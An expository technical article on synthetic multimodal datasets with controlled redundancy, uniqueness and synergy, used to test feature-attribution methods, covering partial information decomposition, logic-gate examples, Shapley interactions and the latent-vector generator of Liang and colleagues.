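# Synthetic multimodal datasets with controlled redundancy, uniqueness and synergy for testing feature attribution

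## Why attribution methods are tested on artificial data

Synthetic multimodal datasets are artificial collections of labelled examples. Each example has two or more types of input, called modalities, such as an image and a text, and the researcher chooses how the label depends on them. These datasets can be used to test feature attribution, a family of methods that assign each input of a machine-learning model, or each group of inputs, a share of one of the model's predictions. For example, if a hospital uses a model to predict a patient's risk from a scan and a written record, a doctor might ask whether the scan, the record or the two in combination raised the score. A feature-attribution method gives an answer, but nobody can check it on real data.

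Information about a label is redundant if either of two modalities supplies it alone, unique if only one of them does, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates redundancy with two letters that contain the same plain message. Its example of synergy is an encrypted message and a second letter explaining how to decrypt it, which reveal the message only when read together. The designer of an artificial dataset can choose among these cases before generating any examples.

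### The missing answer key

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define an attribution for a single prediction as a list of numbers, one per input, each estimating how much that input mattered. A common way to get such a number is to alter or remove one component of the input and record the change in the model's output:

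e_j = f(x) − f(x without component j)

The component can be one number in a table, a patch of an image or a whole modality.

Different methods often give different attributions for the same prediction. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) used four methods to explain one positive prediction from a neural network for diabetes. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values from game theory, identified glucose as the strongest reason for the prediction and counted body-mass index against it. Integrated Gradients, which accumulates the model's gradients between a reference input and the real one, counted body-mass index in favour. If body-mass index pushed the prediction in only one direction, one of these two methods is wrong. Researchers have been slow to settle such cases. Rawal and colleagues report that, of roughly 300 papers proposing explanation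 methods, one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evaluation.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data from the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationship. Either set could be treated as the correct answer for an attribution, and on real data both are usually unknown. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the two differ. Suppose that every X-ray showing a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network will learn to detect the cross, a correct attribution will highlight it, and a user who expects to see the tumour will judge the attribution to be bad.

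Statistics on the data are not enough to determine whether an attribution is correct. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a "suppressor" variable, an input that has no statistical association with the label but influences another input that does. Several popular methods give suppressors non-zero importance. This is an error if attribution should identify inputs associated with the label, but it can be correct if attribution should identify inputs the model uses, because a model may use the suppressor, for instance to subtract noise from the other input.

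Some researchers test attributions without knowing the correct ones. They hide parts of the input according to the attribution and check whether the output changes as it should. One such score, Average Drop, measures how much confidence the model loses when only the regions marked as important are kept. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a map marking every pixel as fully important gets the best possible score, because it leaves the image unchanged. They also tested a map with the value 0.5 on all but two pixels, using 1,000 photographs and four networks. It scored about as well as maps from real attribution methods, both on Average Drop and on a composite score designed to detect trivial maps. They did find a more robust score, but Rawal and colleagues object more generally to this kind of test. They argue that many attribution methods work by perturbing inputs, so a score that also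 perturbs inputs may favour methods that share its assumptions.

### Asking people instead

With multimodal data, another substitute is to ask people how the modalities contribute. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, showed annotators both modalities of an example together with its label and asked for four ratings from 0 to 5. Redundancy (R) was the extent to which the modalities give the same prediction separately and together. Uniqueness (U1 and U2), rated once for each modality, was the extent to which that modality allows a prediction that the other does not. Synergy (S) was the extent to which the two together allow a prediction that neither allows alone. Three annotators rated examples from several public datasets, including questions about images, sentiment in video monologues, humour in talks and sarcasm in television series. The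 main text gives the number of examples per dataset as 50, but the appendix gives it as 10.

Agreement between annotators looked good overall but was no better than chance for some ratings on individual datasets. Across all datasets, Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.72 for R, 0.68 for U1, 0.70 for U2 and 0.72 for S. Average confidence was above 4 out of 5 for every rating. Alpha for U1 and S was −0.14 and −0.03 on the humour dataset UR-FUNNY, and −0.08 and −0.04 on the sarcasm dataset MUStARD. The sentiment dataset MOSEI had similar values. Liang and colleagues attribute the low agreement to subjectivity, since annotators differed on whether a joke is present in the words alone or only in the words together with the video.

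The two sets of figures are compatible only if the overall figures pool all the datasets. If they were averages over datasets, they would be below 0.5 for U1 and S even with perfect agreement on every dataset except these three. Pooling raises measured agreement by including easy distinctions between datasets, such as that a question about an image needs the image while a video monologue is a different sort of case. This hides how little annotators agreed within the harder datasets, where a reference would be most useful.

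*Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a companion study by members of the same group, reports lower overall agreement for the same four questions (0.43, 0.47, 0.54 and 0.49). It also describes a disagreement about questions on images. One annotator consistently rated the image as the dominant, unique source, while the other two chose synergy. Both readings are defensible, since the answer is in the image and the question only selects it. However, the published average ratings for these datasets put uniqueness at zero, which is hard to reconcile with this account of the disagreement. Annotators also found the video datasets harder to rate when the humour or sarcasm was absent. Agreement on synergy was −0.10 in those cases, compared with 0.13 when it was present.

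Ratings also have no natural unit. To compare them with estimates computed from the data, Liang and colleagues rescaled the four ratings to add up to the same total as the four estimates. The comparison can therefore test the proportions but not the total. They report that the largest rating and the largest estimate were for the same quantity on four of six datasets. Their table supports only three, because for sentiment the annotators rated redundancy highest, while the largest estimate was for the unique contribution of language.

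### What controlled data offer

With artificial data, researchers write the rule that produces the label, so they know what the label depends on. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, comparing an explanation with human annotations tests plausibility, meaning agreement with what people expect, while comparing it with artificial data can test fidelity if the data allow only one rationale. The review lists 69 works that use human-annotated datasets and 50 that use synthetic ones.

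Knowing the rule does not by itself show what a trained model does. Domeniconi and colleagues addressed this by pasting geometric shapes onto busy backgrounds and drawing the backgrounds for all six classes from the same distribution, so that no background could help predict the class. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy on new images, from which they infer that the networks relied on the shapes. It is reasonable to infer that the networks used the shapes rather than the backgrounds, but the result does not show which part of a shape a network used. *XAI-Units* (2025) calls for a stricter test that pairs artificial data with handcrafted models whose behaviour is known, because attributions derived from the data are not guaranteed to match an imperfect model. Rawal and colleagues similarly object to any answer key fixed for each example in advance, since an attribution would then get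 the same score whichever model it was supposed to explain.

Artificial data also make it easier to test how a model responds when part of its input is removed. Removing an object from a photograph leaves a hole, and whatever fills it may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by using generated examples, from which they can remove a component without leaving a hole. They build on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial bird images in which a researcher can remove a bird's wings and record how the model's output changes.

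These examples each involve one modality, where the main question is which part of the input matters. With two modalities, a method can identify the right image region and the right word but still be wrong about whether the model combined them. *GridVQA-X* (2026), a recent benchmark for multimodal explanations, tests whether methods capture true synergy between modalities or only respond to the amount of visual input. Testing this requires a dataset with a known amount of synergy, and therefore a definition of synergy that assigns it a number.

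### Information in bits

The usual starting point is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a modality X1 and a label Y it is

I(X1;Y) = Σ p(x1,y) · log2 [ p(x1,y) / ( p(x1) · p(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. The fraction compares how often a value and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two are independent. It is 1 bit when X1 determines a label that is 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. Treating the pair (X1,X2) as a single variable in the same formula gives I(X1,X2;Y), the total information that both modalities carry about the label.

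Partial information decomposition (PID), which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, splits this total into four parts:

I(X1,X2;Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S

I(X1;Y) = R + U1

I(X2;Y) = R + U2

The joint distribution of the inputs and the label fixes the three quantities on the left. There are four unknowns on the right, so one remains free. Adding the last two equations and subtracting the first gives

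R − S = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − I(X1,X2;Y)

which means that mutual information alone determines only the difference between redundancy and synergy. Take a dataset in which X1 carries 0.4 bits about the label, X2 carries 0.3 and the two together carry 0.9. Then S = R + 0.2. If no part may be negative, redundancy can be anything from 0 to 0.3 bits, and synergy anything from 0.2 to 0.5.

Sometimes the equations are enough to determine all four parts. A suppressor variable X2 has I(X2;Y) = 0, so if R and U2 cannot be negative, both must be zero, and whatever X2 adds to the information in X1 is synergy. In general, PID needs a further definition of one of the four parts, which then fixes the other three. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposals and find no consensus on the best, partly because some of the properties people want from such a definition contradict one another. A claim that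 a dataset contains a certain number of bits of synergy therefore always depends on the definition used.

Liang and colleagues adopt the definition from *Quantifying unique information* by Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), known as BROJA after its five authors' initials. It starts from a decision problem in which a person must choose an action whose reward depends on the label, and may look at either X1 or X2 but not both. X1 has unique information if, in some such problem, looking at X1 earns more on average than looking at X2. This depends only on how X1 and X2 each relate to the label, so Bertschinger and colleagues require the amount of unique information to depend on nothing else. By the equations above, redundancy then also depends only on these two relationships.

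To turn this into numbers, imagine two lists, one pairing values of X1 with labels and one pairing values of X2 with labels, when nobody has kept a record of which X1 went with which X2. There are many ways to match the lists up again. Write Δ for the set of all joint distributions q that agree with the true distribution p on both lists, that is, q(x1,y) = p(x1,y) and q(x2,y) = p(x2,y). The definition is then

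S = I_p(X1,X2;Y) − min over q in Δ of I_q(X1,X2;Y)

U1 = min over q in Δ of I_q(X1;Y|X2)

where I(X1;Y|X2) is the information X1 gives about the label to someone who already knows X2. U2 has the same form with the modalities exchanged, and R follows from the equations. The minimum in the first line is the least information that any matching of the lists can have, so synergy is what the true matching adds to it. The same q solves every one of these minimisations, and for small discrete variables a computer can find it by convex optimisation.

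Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that any other non-negative, continuous measure that satisfies the three equations and their requirement gives at most as much uniqueness as BROJA, and at least as much redundancy and synergy. Positive BROJA synergy therefore implies positive synergy under all of those measures, but not necessarily under definitions that reject the requirement.

### Dividing a model's output

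Attribution starts from a model. The Shapley value, which economists use to divide a payout fairly among players, becomes an attribution method when the players are modalities and the payout is the model's output. With two modalities it needs four outputs: v(1,2) with both inputs present, v(1) with only X1, v(2) with only X2, and v(none) with neither. The shares are

φ1 = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1,2) − v(2)]

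φ2 = ½ [v(2) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1,2) − v(1)]

Each share averages what a modality adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second, and together they make up v(1,2) − v(none). Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, use the same four terms to measure how far the modalities work in combination:

interaction = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

Suppose a model's output is 0.5 with neither input, 0.6 with X1, 0.5 with X2 and 0.9 with both. The Shapley values are 0.25 for X1 and 0.15 for X2, and the interaction is 0.3. X2 changes nothing on its own, so its entire Shapley value is half of the interaction. Shapley values always split the interaction equally between the two inputs, and a reader cannot tell from one input's value alone how much of it came from the interaction.

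The meaning of v varies between methods. Hu and colleagues use the model's accuracy on a whole dataset, which requires the true labels. *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025) and *MM-SHAP* (2022), a score for image-and-text models, use the predicted probabilities, so their results do not depend on whether the prediction is correct.

Three of the four outputs also require the model to run without some of its input, which most models cannot do. The standard solution is masking, which replaces the missing input with reference values. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) lists three ways to choose them: a fixed baseline such as all zeros, an average over values drawn from the data regardless of the other inputs, or an average over values that fit the inputs still present. Hu and colleagues use zeros when one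 modality is missing. When both are missing, they replace the model's output with a prediction of the most common class, because the output for an all-zero input depends on arbitrary details of training such as the model's initial weights.

The choice can change the conclusion. Take an additive model, whose score is a(X1) + b(X2) with no joint term. With a fixed baseline, or with values drawn regardless of the other input, everything in the interaction formula cancels and the result is zero, as it should be. With values that fit the remaining input, v(1) becomes a(x1) plus the average of b among examples with that x1, and v(2) changes correspondingly. The interaction is then

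E[a] + E[b] − E[b|x1] − E[a|x2]

where E denotes an average. This need not be zero when the modalities are correlated, so a model that never combines its inputs can still appear to do so.

PID measures information in bits from the joint distribution of inputs and labels and needs no model, whereas feature attribution divides a particular model's output among its inputs. *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (Liang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) likewise distinguishes Shapley values, which measure the interactions a trained model has captured, from redundancy, uniqueness and synergy, which it defines as properties of the data. A model can also predict the right labels using a different rule from the one that generated them.

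## Logic gates on two bits

The smallest controlled datasets have two one-bit inputs and a one-bit label. They don't resemble images or text, but they have so few possible examples that their exact PID can be found with a short calculation. In the copied-bit dataset, both inputs always equal the label. In the other four datasets below, the inputs are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each row of the table has probability ¼.

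| X1 | X2 | Copied bit | Y = X1 | XOR | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | never occurs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | never occurs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

XOR extends to three or more bits as parity, and some datasets add noise to the label. Without noise, the two inputs together determine the label, so the total information I(X1,X2;Y) equals the label's entropy:

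H(Y) = −Σ p(y) · log2 p(y)

The label's entropy is 1 bit when the label values 0 and 1 are equally likely, and 0.811 bits when one of them has probability ¼, as with AND and OR. The table below gives the BROJA values in bits.

| Dataset | I(X1;Y) | I(X2;Y) | Total | R | U1 | U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = X1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
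| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

### Deriving the values

The first three rows follow from the PID equations and the assumption that no part is negative. For the copied bit, R + U1 = 1 and the total is also 1, so U2 and S are both zero. The same argument with the inputs exchanged gives U1 = 0, which leaves R = 1. When Y = X1, the second input carries no information about Y, so R and U2 are zero, U1 is 1 and S is zero. With XOR, neither input alone carries information about the label. Given X1 = 1, for example, the label is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because it depends on X2. R, U1 and U2 are therefore zero, and the whole bit is synergy.

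AND needs more work. If X1 = 0, the label is certainly 0. If X1 = 1, the label equals X2, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so

I(X1;Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311

and I(X2;Y) is the same by symmetry. The equations then give S = R + 0.189, with R anywhere between 0 and 0.311.

The BROJA definition picks one point in this range. For AND, the two lists of input and label values that it matches up are identical: the pair (0,0) has probability ½, and (1,0) and (1,1) have probability ¼ each. One permitted way to match them up therefore makes the inputs equal in every example:

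q(0,0,0) = ½, q(1,1,0) = ¼, q(1,1,1) = ¼

where the three places stand for X1, X2 and Y. Under q, someone who knows X2 learns nothing more from X1, so I_q(X1;Y|X2) = 0. Uniqueness is the minimum of this quantity and cannot be negative, so U1 = 0, and likewise U2 = 0. That leaves R = 0.311 and S = 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5. Exchanging 0 and 1 in both inputs and the label turns AND into OR. Mutual information does not depend on what the values are called, so OR has the same decomposition.

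Liang and colleagues also used these values for AND, OR and XOR to test two estimators of the BROJA quantities. The first, CVX, searches the permitted distributions q by convex optimisation and can handle variables with around 100 values. The second, BATCH, uses neural networks to represent q on small batches of data, so it is suitable for continuous inputs with many dimensions. Both recovered the exact values for all three gates to the two decimal places reported. For CVX, this mainly confirms that the optimisation works. The result is more informative for BATCH because it is an approximation, although two bits are much simpler than the inputs it is meant for. Because both estimators compute BROJA, these tests do not show whether BROJA is the right definition.

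### Redundancy between independent inputs

In the copied bit, the inputs are redundant because they are the same bit. In AND, the inputs are independent, yet the redundancy under BROJA is still 0.311 bits. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (Harder, Salge and Polani, 2012) calls these two cases source redundancy and mechanistic redundancy. Source redundancy is already present in the inputs and appears as mutual information between them. Mechanistic redundancy comes only from the rule that produces the label.

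They explain AND by noting that a 0 on either input makes the output 0. Observing X1 = 0 raises the probability that Y = 0 from ¾ to 1, and so does observing X2 = 0. The two inputs therefore provide some of the same information about the label. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, similarly describes mechanistic redundancy as a sign that the inputs have similar kinds of correlation with the label. Harder and colleagues do not rigorously define either kind of redundancy and acknowledge that the two can be hard to separate when the inputs are correlated. They count all redundancy as mechanistic when the inputs are independent.

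*Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) argues instead that two inputs can specify a label redundantly only if they have some information about each other. The inputs to AND are independent, so AND has no redundancy. Each input then has 0.311 bits of unique information, and the synergy is 0.811 − 0.622 = 0.189 bits. Harder and colleagues attribute this argument to Griffith. According to Liardi and colleagues, Griffith and Koch later introduced the BROJA measure at the same time as Bertschinger's group, and that measure gives AND the redundancy that the earlier argument ruled out.

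Other definitions fall between the two. *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield, 2018) compares five definitions on the AND gate. Williams and Beer's original measure, the measure by Harder's group, and BROJA agree. The other two are Robin Ince's 2017 measure and the paper's own, which defines unique information as the least that the link between one input and the label adds to the total across various combinations of the other links. The last row of the table shows the 2011 argument for comparison.

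| Definition applied to AND | R | U1 and U2, each | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer; Harder and colleagues; BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ince | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
| James and colleagues | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.270 |
| No redundancy between independent inputs | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |

The dispute is about the requirement that uniqueness depend only on how each input relates to the label. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that, under this requirement, two inputs with identical relationships to the label have no unique information, which forces R to be 0.311. Any other value requires rejecting the requirement. One reason to reject it is that when the inputs are (0,1), a person who sees only X1 knows the label and a person who sees only X2 does not, so X1 supplies something X2 lacks. The matching q used in the derivation contains no such examples because its inputs are always equal. James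 and colleagues report the objection that BROJA artificially correlates the inputs in this way and so overestimates redundancy, though they add that this depends on one's view of the roles of inputs and label. Liardi and colleagues also note that extending the decision problems behind the requirement to games produced violations of it.

Every row of the table gives AND some synergy, but it is a different kind of synergy from XOR's. James and colleagues point out that the three pairwise relationships, between the two inputs and between each input and the label, fully determine the AND dataset. If Y = 1 never occurs with X1 = 0 or with X2 = 0, it can only occur at (1,1). In XOR, each pair of variables looks like two independent coin tosses, just as it would if all three bits were unrelated, so the rule can only be identified from the joint distribution of all three.

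### Properties that cannot hold together

The two-bit copy helps to explain why the definitions have not converged. Its inputs are again independent fair bits, but its label is the pair (X1,X2). It seems natural to say that each input contributes 1 bit of unique information and that nothing is redundant, and BROJA gives this result. (Bertschinger and colleagues list the synergy as 1 bit in their examples, but this conflicts with their own proof that it is zero.) The Williams and Beer measure instead gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Harder and colleagues criticise it because it counts equal amounts of information as the same information.

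James and colleagues show that a definition cannot have all of the following properties:

- zero redundancy in the two-bit copy;
- mechanistic redundancy, as in AND;
- target monotonicity, meaning that redundancy cannot increase when the label is replaced by a function of it.

AND is a function of the pair (X1,X2), so by target monotonicity its redundancy cannot exceed that of the two-bit copy, which is zero. The review by Liardi and colleagues includes this result, with the explicit condition that redundancy is never negative. BROJA gives the two-bit copy zero redundancy and is never negative, but it violates target monotonicity. One alternative sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X1;Y) and I(X2;Y). It satisfies target monotonicity and gives AND 0.311 bits of redundancy, but gives the two-bit copy a full bit. A third measure counts only information in variables that both inputs determine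 exactly, which rules out mechanistic redundancy.

Liardi and colleagues also prove that no redundancy measure that satisfies the original PID axioms can obey a chain rule for labels with several parts. These axioms include monotonicity, which means that adding an input never increases redundancy. The counterexample again uses two independent fair bits, X1 and X2. The label has two parts, X1 and Z, where Z is the XOR of the inputs. Under a chain rule, the total redundancy would be the redundancy about one part plus the redundancy about the other once the first is known, and either order would give the same total. Starting with Z gives 0 bits, because neither input alone carries any information about an XOR. Once Z is known, each input determines the other, so both supply X1 and the redundancy is 1 bit, for a total of 1. Starting with X1 gives 0 bits, because X2 carries no information about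 it. Once X1 is known, it provides no further information about Z, so the second step also gives 0 bits and the total is 0. A designer who calculates redundancy part by part for such labels can therefore get an answer that depends on the order.

The argument for zero redundancy in the two-bit copy treats the label as a pair of bits, one from each input. Renaming its four values A, B, C and D hides those bits and makes it less obvious that the inputs share nothing. All 19 measures in the review by Liardi and colleagues give the same results after such renaming, and 13 of them also give zero redundancy when the label is a copy of independent inputs. With three or more inputs, a measure with both properties cannot guarantee that every part of the decomposition is non-negative. This particular conflict does not arise with two inputs.

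Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, conclude from such conflicts that no definition is preferable in every case and that the choice should depend on the problem and the data.

### Which gates are safe reference points

The copied bit, the label equal to one bit, and XOR are safe reference points under any definition with non-negative parts, because the equations alone determine their values. XOR and the one-bit label need only a weaker condition, that redundancy is at least zero and at most the smaller of I(X1;Y) and I(X2;Y). The smaller value is zero in both cases, so redundancy must also be zero. By the properties that Liardi and colleagues list, 14 of the 19 measures meet this condition.

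None of the three is safe under literally every definition. *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information* (2020) allows negative parts, which it interprets as misinformation. Suppose the inputs are (1,1), so that their XOR is 0. The measure asks what follows from knowing only that X1 = 1 or X2 = 1. Three input pairs satisfy this statement, and only one of them has the label 0. The probability of the correct label thus falls from ½ to ⅓, and the redundancy is

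log2(⅓ ÷ ½) = −0.585 bits

The other three inputs give the same value. The PID equations then yield 0.585 bits of unique information for each input and 0.415 bits of synergy. Allowing negative parts does not always lead to this result. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) finds two opposite redundant contributions in XOR that cancel, leaving 1 bit of synergy.

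The 2020 measure also changes the result for the one-bit label. It gives 0.415 bits of redundancy even though X2 is independent of the label, so X2's unique information must be −0.415 bits for the equations to balance. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) reports the same pattern for continuous variables and attributes the redundancy to incidental overlaps. The copied bit still has 1 bit of redundancy under the 2020 measure, but it may not under a recent measure by Lyu and colleagues, which, according to Liardi and colleagues, can assign unique information even to identical inputs.

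AND and OR can be used as reference points only for a named definition of redundancy, uniqueness and synergy. Under every definition with non-negative parts, the synergy of each gate lies between 0.189 and 0.5 bits, so neither can be used as an example without synergy.

Designers can combine the safe gates to get several kinds of information at once. Harder and colleagues describe a dataset in which both inputs contain a common bit, and each also contains a private bit and one of the two bits that feed an XOR. The label consists of the common bit, the two private bits and the XOR output. This gives exactly 1 bit each of R, U1, U2 and S. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that the BROJA values of independent components always add up in this way.

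### What attribution returns

To see what a correct attribution looks like on these gates, one can apply the Shapley formulas to the oracle function, which is the exact labelling rule used in place of a trained model. Uniform masking replaces a missing bit with 0 and 1 equally often and averages the output. For XOR at the input (1,0), the output is 1 with both bits present and ½ in every other case:

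v(1,2) = 1, v(1) = v(2) = v(none) = ½

φ1 = φ2 = ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = 0.25

interaction = 1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = 0.5

For AND at (1,1), v(none) is ¼, because one input pair in four gives a 1. Each Shapley value is ½(½ − ¼) + ½(1 − ½) = 0.375, and the interaction is 1 − ½ − ½ + ¼ = 0.25. The table compares these results with an additive rule, which has no interaction.

| Rule | Input | Output | φ1 | φ2 | Interaction |
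|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | (1,0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| ½·X1 + ½·(1 − X2) | (1,0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| AND | (1,1) | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

At (1,0), XOR and the additive rule have the same output and Shapley values and differ only in the interaction between the inputs, so even correct scores for each input cannot distinguish them.

Averaging the scores over examples does not distinguish the three rules. On XOR, each bit scores 0.25 when the label is 1 and −0.25 when it is 0, so the signed scores average to zero over the four possible inputs, as if neither bit mattered. The same happens with AND and the additive rule, since uniform masking leaves the average output unchanged. Researchers often average absolute values instead, but this gives 0.25 per bit for all three rules. Both averages discard a difference in the individual scores. Under XOR, the score for X1 = 1 changes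 sign when X2 changes, whereas under the additive rule it stays the same.

These figures also depend on the masking method. If zeros replace the missing bits, XOR at (1,0) gives φ1 = 1, φ2 = 0 and no interaction, because X2 is already 0 and masking it changes nothing. At (1,1), the same method gives two Shapley values of zero and an interaction of −2. A zero-baseline method would therefore fail on one input and pass on another in a benchmark that uses XOR as its example of pure synergy.

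The copied-bit data do not determine a single rule. A model could output X1, the average of the two bits, or their AND, and be right on every example that occurs. With uniform masking, the Shapley values at (1,1) are 0.5 and 0 for the first rule, 0.25 each for the second, and 0.375 each for the third, which also has an interaction of 0.25. An answer key for this dataset must therefore specify which rule the model uses. Masking with values that fit the remaining input gives all three rules the same scores, 0.25 per input with an interaction of −0.5. The negative interaction reflects the redundancy in the data, but the scores no longer show which bit the model reads.

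## Shared and private latent vectors: the generator of Liang and colleagues

Two-bit datasets are easy to analyse, but models that handle images or recordings must extract information from many continuous values. Liang and colleagues therefore also tested their estimators, CVX and BATCH, on ten larger synthetic datasets. For each dataset, the generator first draws hidden quantities, called latent variables, and then computes both the inputs and the label from them. Some latents are shared by the modalities and others are private to one of them. Several later studies use the same basic design.

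### From latents to labels

For each example, the generator draws three vectors, z1, z2 and zc, each containing 50 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. It joins z1 and zc and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix T1 to produce the first modality, X1, which has 100 numbers. It produces the second modality, X2, from z2 and zc in the same way, with a second matrix T2. Thus z1 and z2 are each private to one modality, and zc is shared by both.

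The exact sizes are uncertain because the appendix gives T1 as a 50-by-100 matrix, which does not fit a vector of 100 numbers, and lists models with 200 inputs per modality. If T1 is a random square matrix, X1 determines z1 and zc exactly.

The label depends on a vector z, which contains some or all of the latents:

Y = 1 if sigmoid( (1/n) · Σ f(z)_i ) ≥ 0.5, and otherwise Y = 0

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−t), is at least 0.5 exactly when t is at least 0. It therefore has no effect on the label, which is 1 whenever the average of f(z) is at least 0. The function f is a fixed nonlinear transformation with dropout, which sets each number to zero with probability 0.1. The inputs contain no record of which numbers dropout set to zero, so the label is noisy.

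Four datasets are each meant to isolate one kind of information. The label depends on zc alone in the redundancy dataset, on z1 or z2 alone in the two uniqueness datasets, and on z1 and z2 joined in the synergy dataset. The redundancy dataset works like the copied bit, and the uniqueness datasets work like the label that equals one input. In the synergy dataset, z1 alone makes one label more likely than the other, so the synergy is not pure.

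The other six datasets mix these cases. An asterisk means that only half of a vector is used to compute the label, so f(z1\*, z2\*, zc\*) uses half of each. The main text describes this as half of the dimensions, while the appendix describes sampling from the latents for each data point. If the generator selects a new half for every example, this adds more noise. That would be consistent with the accuracies of trained models, since the best model reached 73 to 75% on the four pure datasets but only 66% when all three vectors were halved.

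For feature attribution, this generator provides an answer key only at the level of whole modalities. T1 mixes z1 and zc into every number in X1, so no single number is purely shared or purely private. Even at the modality level, the answer key is incomplete for the redundancy dataset, which, like the copied bit, does not determine which modality a model uses.

### Reported values

The table shows the results for the four pure datasets and the mixed dataset that uses half of each vector. "Truth" is the paper's name for its reference values.

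| Latents in the label | Source of values | R | U1 | U2 | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zc | CVX | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| | BATCH | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.33 |
| | "Truth" | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| z1 | CVX | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| | BATCH | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| | "Truth" | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| z2 | CVX | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| | BATCH | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
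| | "Truth" | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| z1, z2 | CVX | 0.07 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| | BATCH | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| | "Truth" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| z1\*, z2\*, zc\* | CVX | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| | BATCH | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| | "Truth" | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

Liang and colleagues emphasise the relative sizes of the estimates. In each pure dataset, both estimators give the largest value to the intended kind of information. The totals agree much less well, with the reference values roughly two to three times the estimates.

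CVX also estimates 0.05 of synergy in three datasets that have none. Liang and colleagues attribute this to random noise in the labels, but noise that is independent of the inputs only removes information. A likelier cause is that CVX groups similar inputs into clusters before estimating. When the label depends on z1, a cluster of X1 values reflects a mixture of z1 and zc. The X2 cluster carries information about zc that helps separate the two, so X2 acts as a suppressor variable. BATCH does not use clusters and estimates no synergy in these datasets.

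### Turning accuracy into bits

The reference values do not come from the generator's formula. Liang and colleagues trained several models on each dataset, took the accuracy of the best one on test data, and converted it with a bound from Feder and Merhav:

I(X1,X2;Y) ≤ H(Y) + log2(accuracy)

With equally frequent labels, an accuracy of 75% gives 1 + log2(0.75) = 0.585 bits. Liang and colleagues report accuracies of 67 to 75%, which correspond to 0.42 to 0.59 bits. They treat this upper limit as the amount of information in the dataset.

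Accuracy alone does not determine information, which also depends on how certain each prediction can be. The table shows three ways the best possible accuracy could be 75% for a label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| How the 75% arises | Information |
|---|---|
| Every prediction is right with probability 0.75 | 0.189 bits |
| The label depends on whether a normally distributed signal plus equally strong normal noise is positive | 0.279 bits |
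| Half the labels are certain and the other half are coin tosses | 0.5 bits |

The first figure, 1 − h(0.75), is the minimum for this accuracy, where h(p) is the entropy of a label that is 1 with probability p. The third figure is the maximum, because h(p) is never less than twice the probability of a wrong guess, so a 25% error rate leaves at least half a bit of uncertainty. A value of 0.58 bits is therefore impossible for a two-valued label if 75% is the best achievable accuracy. The second case gives 0.279 bits, close to BATCH's total of 0.33, and most resembles the generator, which compares a noisy average with a threshold.

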